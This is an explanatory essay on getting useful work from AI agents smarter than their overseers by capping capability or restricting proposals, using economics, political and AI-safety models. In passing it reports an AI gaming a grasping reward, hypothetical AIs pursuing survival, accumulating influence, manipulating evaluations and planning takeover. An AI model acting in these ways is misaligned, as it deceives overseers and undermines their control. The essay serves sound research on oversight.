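# Getting useful work from agents smarter than their overseers by limiting their capability and their proposals

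## The overseer's problem and the two remedies

People often delegate a task to someone who is better at it, as a patient does to a surgeon, a shareholder to a manager, or a city council to its bridge engineers. They must then decide whether to accept the work, but judging it usually takes the same knowledge they lacked for doing it. Economists have studied this problem in medicine and car repair since the 1970s. In AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, it arises wherever an AI system outperforms the people or weaker AI systems that check its work.

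Two remedies are meant to get useful work out of such a system even when nobody can vouch for its intentions. *Throttling* keeps the system's capability below a ceiling set relative to the overseer's. *Restriction* leaves the capability alone but allows only some of the system's proposals, such as those the overseer can understand. Both remedies exclude some good ideas along with the harmful ones.

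### The terms, in one ordinary case

A bakery owner calls in a heating engineer to reduce her energy costs. She is the *overseer*, the party that delegates a task and decides whether to accept the result. He is the *agent*, the party that takes on the task. A *proposal* is anything he submits for her acceptance, such as a plan to replace the boiler, an answer to a question, or a finished repair. If she lets him do small jobs without asking, those jobs count as proposals too.

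The *capability gap* is how much better he is than she is on some stated measure. The measure needs stating because the gap can vary greatly between measures. He may be much better than she is at diagnosing a boiler, for example, but worse at knowing when the ovens run.

His *bias* is the systematic difference between what he aims at and what she wants. If he earns a margin on parts, he will lean towards jobs that need parts. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what she wants. She wants cheap, safe heating for twenty years but can't observe that this winter, so she looks at the next gas bill. Her *fallback* is whatever she does if she accepts none of his proposals, such as keeping the old boiler going or ringing another firm. A remedy that blocks every proposal leaves her with her fallback, which is tolerable while the boiler works but much less so if it fails in January.

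### Why the better agent is harder to judge

If the owner could have found every proposal herself, the engineer would only save her time. She hires him for ideas she would not have had. These are also the hardest for her to assess, because assessing an idea takes mostly the same knowledge as finding it. But some ideas are much easier to check than to find. Someone who could never work out a safe's combination can check a suggested one in seconds. Restricting the engineer to proposals the owner can understand is useful only to the extent that such cases are common.

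Chess and Go offer a small, clean instance. Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, a chapter on AI systems that carry out tasks on request, point out that experts in these games already struggle to tell an AI's blunders from its strokes of brilliance. They expect the difficulty to grow outside board games, where consequences are harder to trace and AI systems act faster than people can follow. Ability also widens an agent's *reach*, the range of acts and situations open to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the persistence with which its long-running models solve hard problems also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. (Whether a smarter agent is a worse delegate on balance is a separate question.)

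Economists call services that the buyer cannot judge *credence goods*. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a car repair. The customer can see whether the car runs afterward, but if it does, he cannot tell whether it needed the new engine he paid for or a minor adjustment. The seller can exploit this by doing too much (overtreatment), doing too little (undertreatment), or doing a small job and billing for a large one. A customer who can make the diagnosis himself may not face this problem. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. That comparison is only suggestive, since doctors' families may also differ from other people in health.

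A field experiment gives firmer evidence. In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent one test patient with the same x-ray to 180 randomly selected Swiss dentists. The patient had a superficial lesion confined to the enamel, which should not be filled according to the Swiss guidelines and four reference dentists. Fifty dentists (28%) recommended fillings anyway. They proposed between one and six fillings each, and together they named 13 different teeth.

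The scatter across 13 teeth looks like honest error, at least in part, but there were also signs of bias. Dentists with emptier diaries recommended fillings more often, as one would expect if dentists with idle time were tempted to overtreat. Each extra day's wait for an appointment lowered the probability of a recommendation by more than a percentage point. The prospect of a second opinion did little to discipline these agents. On some visits the patient mentioned that he had also sent his x-ray to an internet platform for a diagnosis, and this made no significant difference to the rate of recommendations.

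Gottschalk and colleagues could count the bad recommendations because they had four dentists of their own to determine the right answer. If an agent is better than every available expert, its overseer cannot assemble such a panel.

### Wanting something else, and serving the wrong measure

An agent may have goals its overseer doesn't share, like a dentist who recommends a needless filling to occupy a free afternoon. An agent with no goals of its own can also harm its overseer by doing exactly what is rewarded by the measure used to judge it.

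Medicine has a well-documented case. Researchers often test a treatment against a surrogate endpoint, which *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* defines as a marker meant to substitute for how a patient feels, functions or survives. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppress extra heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack, on the theory that fewer extra beats would mean fewer sudden deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that investigators gave 755 patients either encainide or flecainide and gave 743 a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but the investigators stopped the trial early, after a mean follow-up of ten months, because the drugs had raised the risk of death from arrhythmia 3.6-fold and of death from any cause 2.5-fold. A doctor told to reduce extra beats could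 have done so with these drugs while more of her patients died.

Few surrogates fail as badly as that one, but errors in the same direction seem to be common. According to *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overestimate the health benefit of treatments by more than 40%.

Both failures have counterparts in the training of AI systems. Tallinn and Ngo describe an experiment in which a person rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The AI learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. The proxy was at fault, because it rewarded the appearance of a grasp. Training can also instil the wrong aim when the reward is right. Tallinn and Ngo imagine an AI that learns to follow instructions in a virtual world full of disabling traps. It will learn to avoid the traps, since a disabled system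 cannot finish its task. But an AI that pursues survival for its own sake would earn nearly the same reward as one that avoids traps only in order to obey, so training is not guaranteed to produce the obedient one.

The distinction matters because a better measure would have spared the heart patients but would do little about a dentist who already knows that the tooth is sound. To the overseer, the two failures can look identical, because in both she receives a proposal that seems good and is not. Throttling and restriction act on the proposals regardless of why bad ones arise, which is a large part of their appeal when an AI system's aims are in doubt.

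### Six proposals

Suppose the bakery's engineer has thought of six proposals for the owner. He earns a margin on parts and a bonus based on how much he cuts the first year's bill, and the "appeal" column reflects both. All the numbers are invented. Capability runs from 0 to 10, with the owner at 2 and the engineer at 9, so the gap is 7. The owner's fallback is to change nothing, which is worth 0.

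| Proposal | Value to the owner | Appeal to the engineer | Capability needed to find it | Can she understand it? | Throttling at 5 | Restriction to what she understands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulate the hot-water pipes | +2 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Keeps | Keeps |
| Treat the boiler water against scale | +3 | 2 | 4 | No | Keeps | Removes |
| Replace a sound pump inside a sealed unit | −2 | 5 | 4 | No | Keeps | Removes |
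| Reorder the day's baking so that each oven starts warm | +5 | 3 | 7 | Yes | Removes | Keeps |
| Retune the boiler and the ventilation together | +9 | 4 | 8 | No | Removes | Removes |
| Retune them further, so that the bill drops again and damp slowly rots the roof | −10 | 8 | 9 | No | Removes | Removes |

The sound pump is the same kind of case as the needless filling. The rotting roof is like the heart drugs, because the bill, which is the proxy, improves while what the owner cares about gets worse.

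The engineer submits the one proposal he likes most, and the owner accepts it unless she can see that it is bad. With no remedy, he retunes the system too far and she loses 10. Limiting him to capability 5 cuts the gap from 7 to 3 and protects the roof, but he now sells her the pump and she loses 2, which is still worse than making no change. With only the restriction on his proposals, he proposes the new baking schedule and she gains 5. With both remedies, she gets insulated pipes, worth 2.

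If his aims matched hers exactly, he would choose the careful retuning without either remedy, and she would gain 9. Throttling would reduce her gain to 3 and the restriction would reduce it to 5, so both remedies for a dishonest agent would leave her worse off in this case.

This does not show that restriction is the better remedy. Without the pump and the baking schedule, the biased engineer yields 3 under throttling and 2 under restriction. Which remedy is better depends on how many harmful proposals are easy to find and how many good ones are hard to find but easy to check, and an invented table is not evidence of either number in real work.

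### Ceilings and rules

Let *k(p)* be the capability needed to find proposal *p*. Throttling capability at a ceiling *c* allows every proposal with *k(p)* ≤ *c*. Restricting proposals allows every proposal in a *permitted set* *P*, and whether a proposal is in *P* need not depend on *k*.

A permitted set can rest on many tests besides understanding. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines one for AI agents, called a delegation envelope, as the set of actions that meet four conditions: semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional. The system may act on its own inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. Often nobody can be certain that an action *a* meets the conditions, so a second version of the definition requires only that the probability of its meeting all four be at least α(*R*(*a*)), where *R*(*a*) is the action's severity score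 and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. An AI system might then need much more assurance to move money than to draft a letter. None of the four conditions limits how capable the system may be.

For the bakery, throttling means hiring an apprentice who has never thought of the settings that would rot the roof. Restriction means keeping the master engineer and telling him to submit only what the owner can follow. He knows those settings and what he would earn from them, so the owner's rule has to hold against his incentive to break it. Throttling works only if the owner has judged the apprentice's ability correctly and he is still able enough to be worth hiring. *Superintelligence 13*, a summary of the control methods in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, notes that it may be hard to limit a system's abilities enough to avoid danger while keeping the system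 useful.

A single design can use both remedies. Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable* sketches an AI that guides a surgical robot. Its designers would throttle particular abilities by leaving out most knowledge unrelated to surgery, biology or medicine, and by keeping the AI from understanding its test simulation well enough to break it. They would also restrict the AI to plans that obey constraints, such as a ban on damaging the patient's organs without the human operator's approval. When uncertainty is high and a mistake would be grave, the human surgeon takes over as the fallback.

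*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three other kinds of safeguard that are easy to confuse with these two remedies: alignment, monitoring and security. Alignment changes what the agent aims at. The bakery owner would do this if she based the engineer's pay on twenty years' savings, minus repairs, instead of one year's bill. Monitoring means watching what the agent does so that someone can step in, as with a damp sensor in the bakery roof that goes off while there is still time to turn the ventilation back up. Security, which includes physical confinement, limits what the agent can access, whatever it proposes, as a locked plant room keeps the engineer away from the controls until the owner opens the door.

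## Whether a smarter agent makes a worse delegate

Limiting an agent's capability deprives the overseer of every good idea that only a more capable agent would have. The limit can benefit her only if, past some point, more capable agents would leave her worse off. That is a strange thing to believe about delegates in general. People who need a surgeon usually want the best one they can get, even though they can't check the work, and people don't choose a less capable accountant to protect themselves against fraud.

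*W(k)* is what the overseer ends up with when the agent has capability *k*. Throttling makes sense only if *W* falls somewhere as *k* rises. *W* doesn't have to fall below her fallback, since a drop from a large gain to a small one is reason enough for a ceiling. For the bakery owner who accepts whatever she can't fault, *W* falls and also ends up below her fallback. She gains 2 from an engineer of capability 2, loses 2 from one of capability 4 and loses 10 from one of capability 9. But those numbers are invented, and some economists doubt that real delegation follows anything like this pattern.

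### Hanson's denial

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, was answering Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems become extremely good at pursuing whatever people can easily measure, such as profits or the number of complaints to the police. The measures drift away from what people wanted, and people gradually lose their hold on where society is going. Hanson read this as a claim about delegation, on which economists have a very large literature. (They call the overseer the "principal".)

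Economists measure the problems of delegation in two ways. An *agency rent* is the extra that an agent earns because the overseer and rival agents can't see everything he knows and does. An *agency failure* is a shortfall in what the overseer gets. Hanson finds it plausible that both grow roughly in proportion to the activity, so people who do twice as much through their agents and get twice the value also lose about twice as much. Suppose an agent of capability *k* produces value *V(k)* and a fixed share *s* of it is lost. The overseer then keeps *W(k)* = (1 − *s*)*V(k)*, which rises as long as *V* does. While *V* is rising, *W* can fall only if the lost share grows fast enough to outweigh the gain. For example, if the overseer used to lose 20% of the value and a smarter agent doubles that value, she is worse off only if she now loses more than 60%.

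Hanson knows of nothing in the literature to support growth like that. Economists have found that delegation gets harder when the agent's information and actions are better hidden, outcomes are noisier, the parties are more impatient or risk-averse, or agents are harder to replace or can coordinate more easily. They have not found that it gets harder when agents are smarter, all else equal. They usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, which Hanson equates with being infinitely smart, yet the rents they calculate are typically modest. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to run the kingdom, and suspects that the child does better with abler ministers. He puts the burden of argument on those who think AI systems will be different, though he doesn't claim to have proved that they will be the same.

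Hanson's argument depends heavily on "all else equal". Some items on his own list, especially hidden information, could easily get worse as agents get smarter. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, expects highly capable AI agents to be costly to monitor, especially if they work at superhuman speed and scale. In the comments under his own post, Hanson argued that only particular kinds of information cause agency failures, such as information about the agent's own ability and effort, and that smarter agents needn't have much more of it. That seems too narrow. When Swiss dentists recommended needless fillings, their advantage over the patient came from being able to read the x-ray and had little to do with how hard they worked.

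### An overseer as clever as the agent

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reviewed the economics literature to see whether it counts against scenarios like Christiano's. They concluded that it provides little evidence either way, mainly because economists rarely study an overseer who is less capable than the agent. After what they describe as extensive searching, including conversations with several contract theorists, they found two papers in which the overseer's rationality is more limited than the agent's. They didn't explain how they searched, so the count is rough. Economists who limit anyone's rationality usually limit the agent's, because they have in mind cases like a firm that writes contracts for confused customers. Hanson said in the comments that models of limited overseers with perfectly rational agents do exist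 and don't show huge added rents. If there are only a few such models, neither side can rely on them much.

The missing case matters because a perfectly rational overseer has a protection that a real one may lack. One commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that she can always decline to delegate, so she never expects to do worse than her fallback, however clever the agent is. In the bakery example, suppose the owner can't tell the engineer's opaque proposals apart, but she knows his incentives and everything he might propose. She can then work out that whenever his ability goes beyond pipe insulation, the opaque proposal he likes best is a bad one. She therefore refuses all the opaque proposals and accepts only what she understands. He submits the pipe insulation if that is the best he can find, and the baking schedule once he is able enough to think of it. As his capability rises, her gain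 goes from 2 to 5 and never falls. The same engineer caused harm in the original story because the owner trusted proposals she could not understand, and a model that assumes full rationality leaves out such owners.

She also needs to know what the engineer could do. Carlier and Davidson note that in the vast majority of economic models the overseer knows every action open to the agent, whereas many accounts of AI catastrophe depend on an action nobody thought of. They described to the microeconomist Daniel Garrett a case in which people ask an advanced AI system to reduce carbon dioxide. Garrett replied that an overseer who thinks only of carbon sequestration, and overlooks a chemical reaction that would kill everyone, could end up rewarding the AI for killing everyone. He suggested that economists may have seen little reason to write this up because it follows so directly from assuming that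 the overseer overlooks an action. He added that nobody should read their literature as showing that such things can't happen.

Hanson was not persuaded by Carlier and Davidson. He replied that real employers must often be unaware of what their agents could do, and that if economists had missed a large part of real agency problems by leaving this out, other economists would have had every reason to fill the gap. He also thought that models whose conclusions follow quickly from their assumptions can still be useful, as supply and demand is. He was right to ask for models, but his argument from the lack of such work is strongest for agents about as clever as their employers, because those are the only agents economists have had experience with. Carlier and Davidson granted that unawareness on the scale of the AI scenarios would break with the past. They thought such a break would follow fairly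 naturally from a sudden and massive gap in intelligence, which is the point in dispute.

Christiano's position was milder than the one Hanson attacked. He told Carlier and Davidson that he expected ordinary rents, and that AI would probably still increase people's absolute wealth. His worry was that AI systems would use those rents to build up influence, so that people's share of control over the future would shrink, with open conflict as the worst case. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to a conflict. An overseer could therefore be satisfied with every delegation and still regret their combined effect, which would not show up in a measure of what she gets from each task.

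### Deposed kings

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, responded to Hanson's example of a young monarch by listing several rulers who had been in roughly that position. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the ten-year-old king Athitayawong reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him.

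Armstrong argues that economists study delegation where courts and rivals punish the worst betrayals. A manager can pad his expenses but can't usually seize the company and imprison the shareholders. The rents that agents extract may therefore be modest because courts restrain them, and Armstrong thinks nobody should count on institutions being able to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI systems. Carlier and Davidson give this argument less weight, because they expect people to stop using AI systems that they can't hold to an agreement. One of their readers doubted this, since people might keep using such systems for a long time if the early losses were small and the benefits large.

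The kings are weak evidence about the effect of capability, though. Hanson replied that a few failures with smart agents hardly show that agency problems are larger on average when agents are smarter. A commenter on Armstrong's post complained of selection bias and suggested that a better test would compare how often advisers depose child rulers and adult ones. Adults are presumably harder to outwit, so equal rates would suggest that the gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser does little harm. Nobody in the exchange had the figures. Armstrong's examples do show that an overseer can lose everything by delegating when no court protects them. Another commenter concluded that smarter agents would make outcomes more variable, with better successes and worse failures, which fits both sides fairly well. An overseer might accept that trade if, unlike a king, they could survive any single failure.

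### An adviser who knows when to change sides

In the comments, Hanson had asked for concrete models in which intelligence creates large agency problems. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin had published one years earlier, in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits them with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

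The players are a ruler, his chief adviser (the vizier) and an enemy who wants the throne. The ruler chooses how competent an adviser to appoint. When the enemy approaches the adviser, he chooses whether to stay loyal or change sides, and he wants to end up with the winner. A competent adviser governs better than an incompetent one, but he is also more dangerous to the ruler because he can better tell when betrayal would benefit him.

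A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the ruler's choice of adviser depends on how likely a plot is. The adviser gets 2 for staying loyal, 10 for joining a plot that succeeds and −10 for joining one that fails. Three plots in ten would succeed with his help, and the rest would fail anyway. A dull adviser can't tell them apart, so he expects 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 from joining and stays loyal. A sharp one can, so he joins only the plots that will succeed. Suppose the throne is worth 100 to the ruler and a sharp adviser's better government is worth 10. If a plot arises with probability *m*, the ruler's expected loss from appointing the sharp adviser is 100 × 0.3 × *m*, or 30*m*, so the ruler should appoint him only if *m* is below one third.

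Choosing a dull adviser is a form of throttling, and it stops working if more than six plots in ten would succeed. Even an adviser who can't tell which plots will succeed then does better by joining all of them, and the ruler gets bad government and no protection. The only dangerous ability is judging plots. A minister who was brilliant at irrigation but hopeless at judging plots would suit the ruler well, so limiting general competence is crude if a more precise limit is available.

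In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists called the model a "toy model", a kind often impractical for precise estimates and forecasts. It explains why a frightened ruler would want less competent advisers, but doesn't measure how often rulers choose them. In a later dynamic model by Egorov and Sonin, repression reduces the threat to a ruler but gives him more to lose, so he puts more weight on loyalty than on competence. Bad decisions and repression then reinforce each other. Egorov and Sonin cite Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivization as monumental miscalculations that better-informed subordinates had no chance of preventing.

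### A goal with something left out

Unlike the vizier, the agent in the other model has no ambitions of its own and does exactly what its overseer told it to do. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by *L* attributes, all of which the overseer values. She can't list them all, so she gives the agent a proxy that depends on *J* of them, with *J* < *L*. The agent then raises the proxy's value step by step for as long as it can.

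The result depends on the assumption that resources are limited. A constraint *C(s)* ≤ 0 determines which states *s* of the world are possible, and *C* rises with every attribute, so increasing one leaves less room for the others. Once *C(s)* reaches 0, the agent can raise an attribute in the proxy only by lowering another, and lowering one that the proxy omits does not reduce the proxy's value.

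Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. In the calculation below, revenue and engagement start at 2 each, the other two equally split whatever is left, and nothing can go below zero.

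| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimization helps, because revenue and engagement were scarce and easy to raise. True value peaks when all four attributes are equal. After that, each extra unit of revenue takes away more than one unit of the unmeasured attributes. True value drops below its starting level only when the proxy has reached about 96% of its maximum, so in this example a designer who stopped the system somewhat early would have lost very little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every choice of two attributes for the proxy eventually leads to a loss.

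They prove two general results. First, if the process settles down, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could still trade a little of it for something the proxy counts. This need not be a disaster, because the lowest value might be tolerable. The second result gives the condition for disaster. Suppose that for every level of value *u*, the set of possible states worth at least *u* to the overseer is compact, which loosely means that a big enough push in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. If some neglected attribute can also fall far enough, optimizing the proxy eventually takes true value below any given level. The converse holds too, so without compactness there is no such guarantee. One case that satisfies the condition is steadily diminishing returns, where each further unit of resources spent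 on an attribute adds less value, tending to zero.

The theorem depends on how far the agent has pushed the proxy, not on how intelligent the agent is, so it applies equally to slow and fast optimizers. It bears on capability only if a more capable agent pushes the proxy further before someone stops it, which seems likely but is an extra assumption. The theorem also assumes that the overseer never changes the proxy. Carlier and Davidson pass on an objection from the researcher Ben Garfinkel that people seem to have relied on more proxies and optimized them harder since the industrial revolution, yet life has kept getting better. This may be partly because people revise their measures when they notice what is going wrong.

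Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze how much it helps to revise the agent's proxy objective. If the agent can waste resources arbitrarily, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once, which gains nothing. Revision helps if the agent sacrifices one attribute only to raise another, the overseer regularly resets the proxy to the attributes that matter most to her at that moment, and the agent changes the world slowly enough between resets. She then gains at every step until the attributes she left out matter as much as the ones she included. Limiting the agent's speed relative to the overseer's is a form of throttling. In theory, a restriction also works. If the agent must hold every unmentioned attribute constant, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain, but it is hard to make an agent leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down. With both the restriction and regular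 resets, the process converges on the best possible state.

Other theoretical work finds a similar fall without scarce resources. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a proxy that gives a small reward for a means to the overseer's goal. In the paper's main example, reaching the goal gives the full reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state that gives little. If the proxy gives even a twentieth of the full reward for staying at the means, an agent that maximizes its average reward stays there forever. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several works that discuss limiting optimization as a remedy for flawed objectives, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper and a study by Gao and colleagues of what happens as a proxy is optimized harder.

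### What the premise needs

The case for a capability ceiling depends on either a bias in the agent or a flaw in the proxy. An engineer who wanted exactly what the bakery owner wants would only become more useful to her as his ability grew, partly because he would make fewer honest mistakes.

It also requires an overseer who can't reliably see the harm in time. If she could, she would refuse the proposal or stop the work, and her fallback would limit her losses. Christiano's reply to the story of the young monarch suggests that the fallback itself can get worse. He wrote that the child is worse off when the king next door acquires much smarter advisers, because the competition forces the child to defer more and more to advisers whose work has become too complex to follow. Limiting the capability of the child's own advisers would not help with that, and would probably lose the kingdom sooner.

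Finally, harm has to grow faster than benefit over some range of capability, and Hanson's proportional losses are a real obstacle to this. The vizier model meets the condition because the ruler loses the throne all at once, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model meets it because each further gain in the proxy sacrifices more of everything else. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) suggests another way to meet it, with an agent that divides its effort between doing the work and manipulating the evaluation of the work. As the agent's capability grows, manipulation may become more rewarding than work. The overseer's welfare would then rise up to some level of capability and might fall just above it. The paper calls the range where it may fall a "capability trap". The trap is only a conjecture, and it depends on another conjecture and on a sufficiently sharp switch from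 work to manipulation. On this account, the trap begins when the agent's ability to corrupt the evaluation outgrows the evaluation, so a better evaluator could safely employ a smarter agent.

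## Throttling: what is limited and how

A ceiling *c* on an agent's capability *k*, so that *k* ≤ *c*, can be absolute or relative. An *absolute* ceiling is a fixed number, such as *c* = 5. A *relative* ceiling limits the gap between the agent's capability and the overseer's capability *h*, for example *c* = *h* + 3. As long as the bakery owner's capability is 2, both ceilings limit the engineer's capability to 5.

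The two ceilings give different results when her capability changes. Suppose a course raises her to 4, so she can now see that the pump is sound. Under the relative ceiling, the engineer may work at 7, and the proposal he likes best among those she won't reject is the new baking schedule, which is worth 5 to her. Under the absolute ceiling, he stays at 5 and she gets treated boiler water, worth 3. If she then leaves a nephew of capability 0 in charge for August, the relative ceiling drops to 3 and the nephew gets insulated pipes, while under the absolute ceiling the engineer still works at 5 and the nephew buys the pump.

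A relative ceiling fits the purpose better, but it is much harder to apply because someone has to keep measuring the agent and its overseer on the same scale. An absolute ceiling needs only one number, which a regulator or company can set in advance.

Developers limit capability indirectly, by restricting things they expect it to depend on. They can limit the computing power used to train or run a system, its memory, how long it may reason before answering, what it learns about, or how many candidate proposals it may search through before submitting one. Limits on use are easier to undo than limits on training, which produce a system that lacks the ability. A model allowed to reason for only a minute could reason for a day if someone changed a setting.

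### From a comment thread to artificial stupidity

An early discussion of throttling under that name appears in an undated comment on *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, an essay about probability by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky published the essay on 5 October 2008, according to MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] My Bayesian Enlightenment*.

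A reader named David asked Yudkowsky whether he had considered "AGI throttling". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can handle roughly the range of problems a person can.) David argued that if intelligence can be measured, and risk to humanity rises with it, then controlling the level of intelligence also bounds the risk. His crude example was to give the system computing power X to get intelligence Y, with Y set at the level of an average human.

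He wanted to teach a human-level AI morality, as people teach children, rather than use it for labor. He then wanted to look inside it and see what it had learned, which nobody can do with a human mind. That might show how to build a more powerful AI that was safe.

A reader named Phil replied that an AI at human level would be of limited value and one slightly above it could be dangerous, since humans are already clever enough to invent technologies that threaten everyone. Another reader, Ben, compared the plan to pointing a superweapon at the world with the safety catch on. David answered that he meant to build something that was never a superweapon. He had in mind a weak agent, which people still confuse with the restrained strong agent Ben pictured.

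Nick Bostrom devotes a section of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to the idea, which he calls "stunting". One of his options is to limit the system's information. According to *Superintelligence 13*'s summary of his view, this doesn't guarantee that a strong AI will stay ignorant, because it may infer a great deal from very little. A summary published by IEET, an institute for technology ethics, adds that Bostrom thinks the controls must be in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to impose them afterwards. *Superintelligence 13* also notes that stunting is only a temporary measure, since a less careful developer can build an unstunted AI that overtakes the stunted one.

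The most specific proposal came ten years after Yudkowsky's essay. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed making an AGI no more capable than an average person. They took the phrase "artificial stupidity" from chatbots that make typing errors to seem human. The paper surveys the limits of the human brain and recommends similar or stricter ones for the machine.

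| Resource | Human benchmark | Recommended limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | At most 10¹⁵ bits | Much less than the brain; anything over 10 GB is unsafe |
| Working memory | About seven items | Two or three pointers to items in long-term storage |
| Memory access | No clear estimate | Slower retrieval than a person's |
| Response time | Up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image; longer for choices among many options | Artificial delays that grow with the complexity of the input or decision |
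| Operations per second | At most 10¹⁷ | A cap, but never as the only limit |
| Changes to its own code | (none given) | A hard-coded ban, or encrypted source code |

It is hard to translate a resource into a level of intelligence, and the storage limit is an example. Trazzi and Yampolskiy chose 10 GB because the compressed text of the English Wikipedia took up about 12 GB, and they thought that an AGI with an offline copy would be superintelligent in quality, since it would have all human knowledge at hand. GPT-3, a language model released two years later, had 175 billion parameters, which fill 350 GB at two bytes each, and it was nowhere near superintelligent. For that design, the limit was too low by a factor of at least 35. For a more efficient design it might be too high, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy suspected. They quote Alan Turing's guess that ten million bits would be a practicable amount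 of storage for a machine that can pass as human in conversation.

They also said that hardware limits aren't enough on their own, because a system no faster than a person could still think much better. The brain evolved for particular tasks and may use its operations wastefully, so a machine could do more with fewer operations per second. They therefore wanted software limits as well, including fourteen human cognitive biases. The planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long things will take, would keep the AI from successfully planning a takeover. The spotlight effect would make it overestimate how closely people were watching.

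This is the weakest part of the proposal. The planning fallacy hasn't stopped people from carrying out many coups. Confirmation bias is supposed to strengthen the AI's belief that helping humans is worthwhile, but it would equally strengthen the opposite belief if the AI started with that one. Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that some of these biases lead to irrational behavior and call for caution in building them in. They are less cautious about manipulation. They argue that an AI of at most human intelligence couldn't talk its overseers into changing its code because it would lack superhuman powers of persuasion, but con artists manipulate people without such powers.

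They acknowledge several limitations. The design assumes that developers will reach AGI by emulating the brain with neural networks. A ban on self-improvement may be very hard to enforce, and could conflict with keeping the system open to correction. A system this constrained might not be generally intelligent at all. The design also doesn't show how to build a safe superintelligence later. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, nevertheless treat artificial stupidity as one of two modern paradigms of AI safety. They say the other, "eternal creativity", overlaps with it on many short-term measures but differs fundamentally on long-term solutions.

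### Search, where the dial is a number

Researchers have measured the effects of increasing one ingredient of capability, search. *Best-of-n sampling* is a simple form of search. A language model writes *n* answers to the same request, a scoring program rates them, and the overseer sees only the highest-scoring one. The score is a proxy for what she wants. Raising *n* makes the agent better at satisfying the proxy without changing the model, so *n* is a control on capability that anyone can set exactly.

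To plot the results, researchers need to know how far a given *n* moves the answers away from the model's ordinary ones. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they separate. For best-of-*n* it has a neat formula. Let *u* be the share of the model's ordinary answers that score below a given answer. For one ordinary answer, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n*, its density is *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. KL is the average logarithm of that density under the new distribution. The average of ln *u* there is −1/*n*, so

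KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

This assumes no ties in the scores. KL grows only logarithmically with the number of samples, so moving the answers much further takes far more samples. Going from 1,000 samples to 10,000 adds only about 2.3 to KL.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), measured how the true value of the answers changes along this scale. They couldn't ask people to judge so many answers, so they let a large scoring model play the part of the human and trained smaller models on its verdicts to serve as proxies. As they searched harder against a proxy, the verdict of the large model first improved and then got worse. With *d* as the square root of KL, a simple curve fitted the best-of-*n* results:

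true reward = *d*(*a* − *b* × *d*).

Here *a* reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and *b* reflects how quickly its errors reduce that benefit. The curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). The table uses invented values, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.3, and shows the gain in reward over a single ordinary answer.

| Answers sampled (*n*) | KL | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
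| 16 | 1.84 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 0.40 |

The best ceiling is about 43 samples, but anything between 16 and 150 is nearly as good, and the gain from search disappears completely only at around 180,000. Getting the ceiling wrong therefore does much less harm here than in the rotting roof example.

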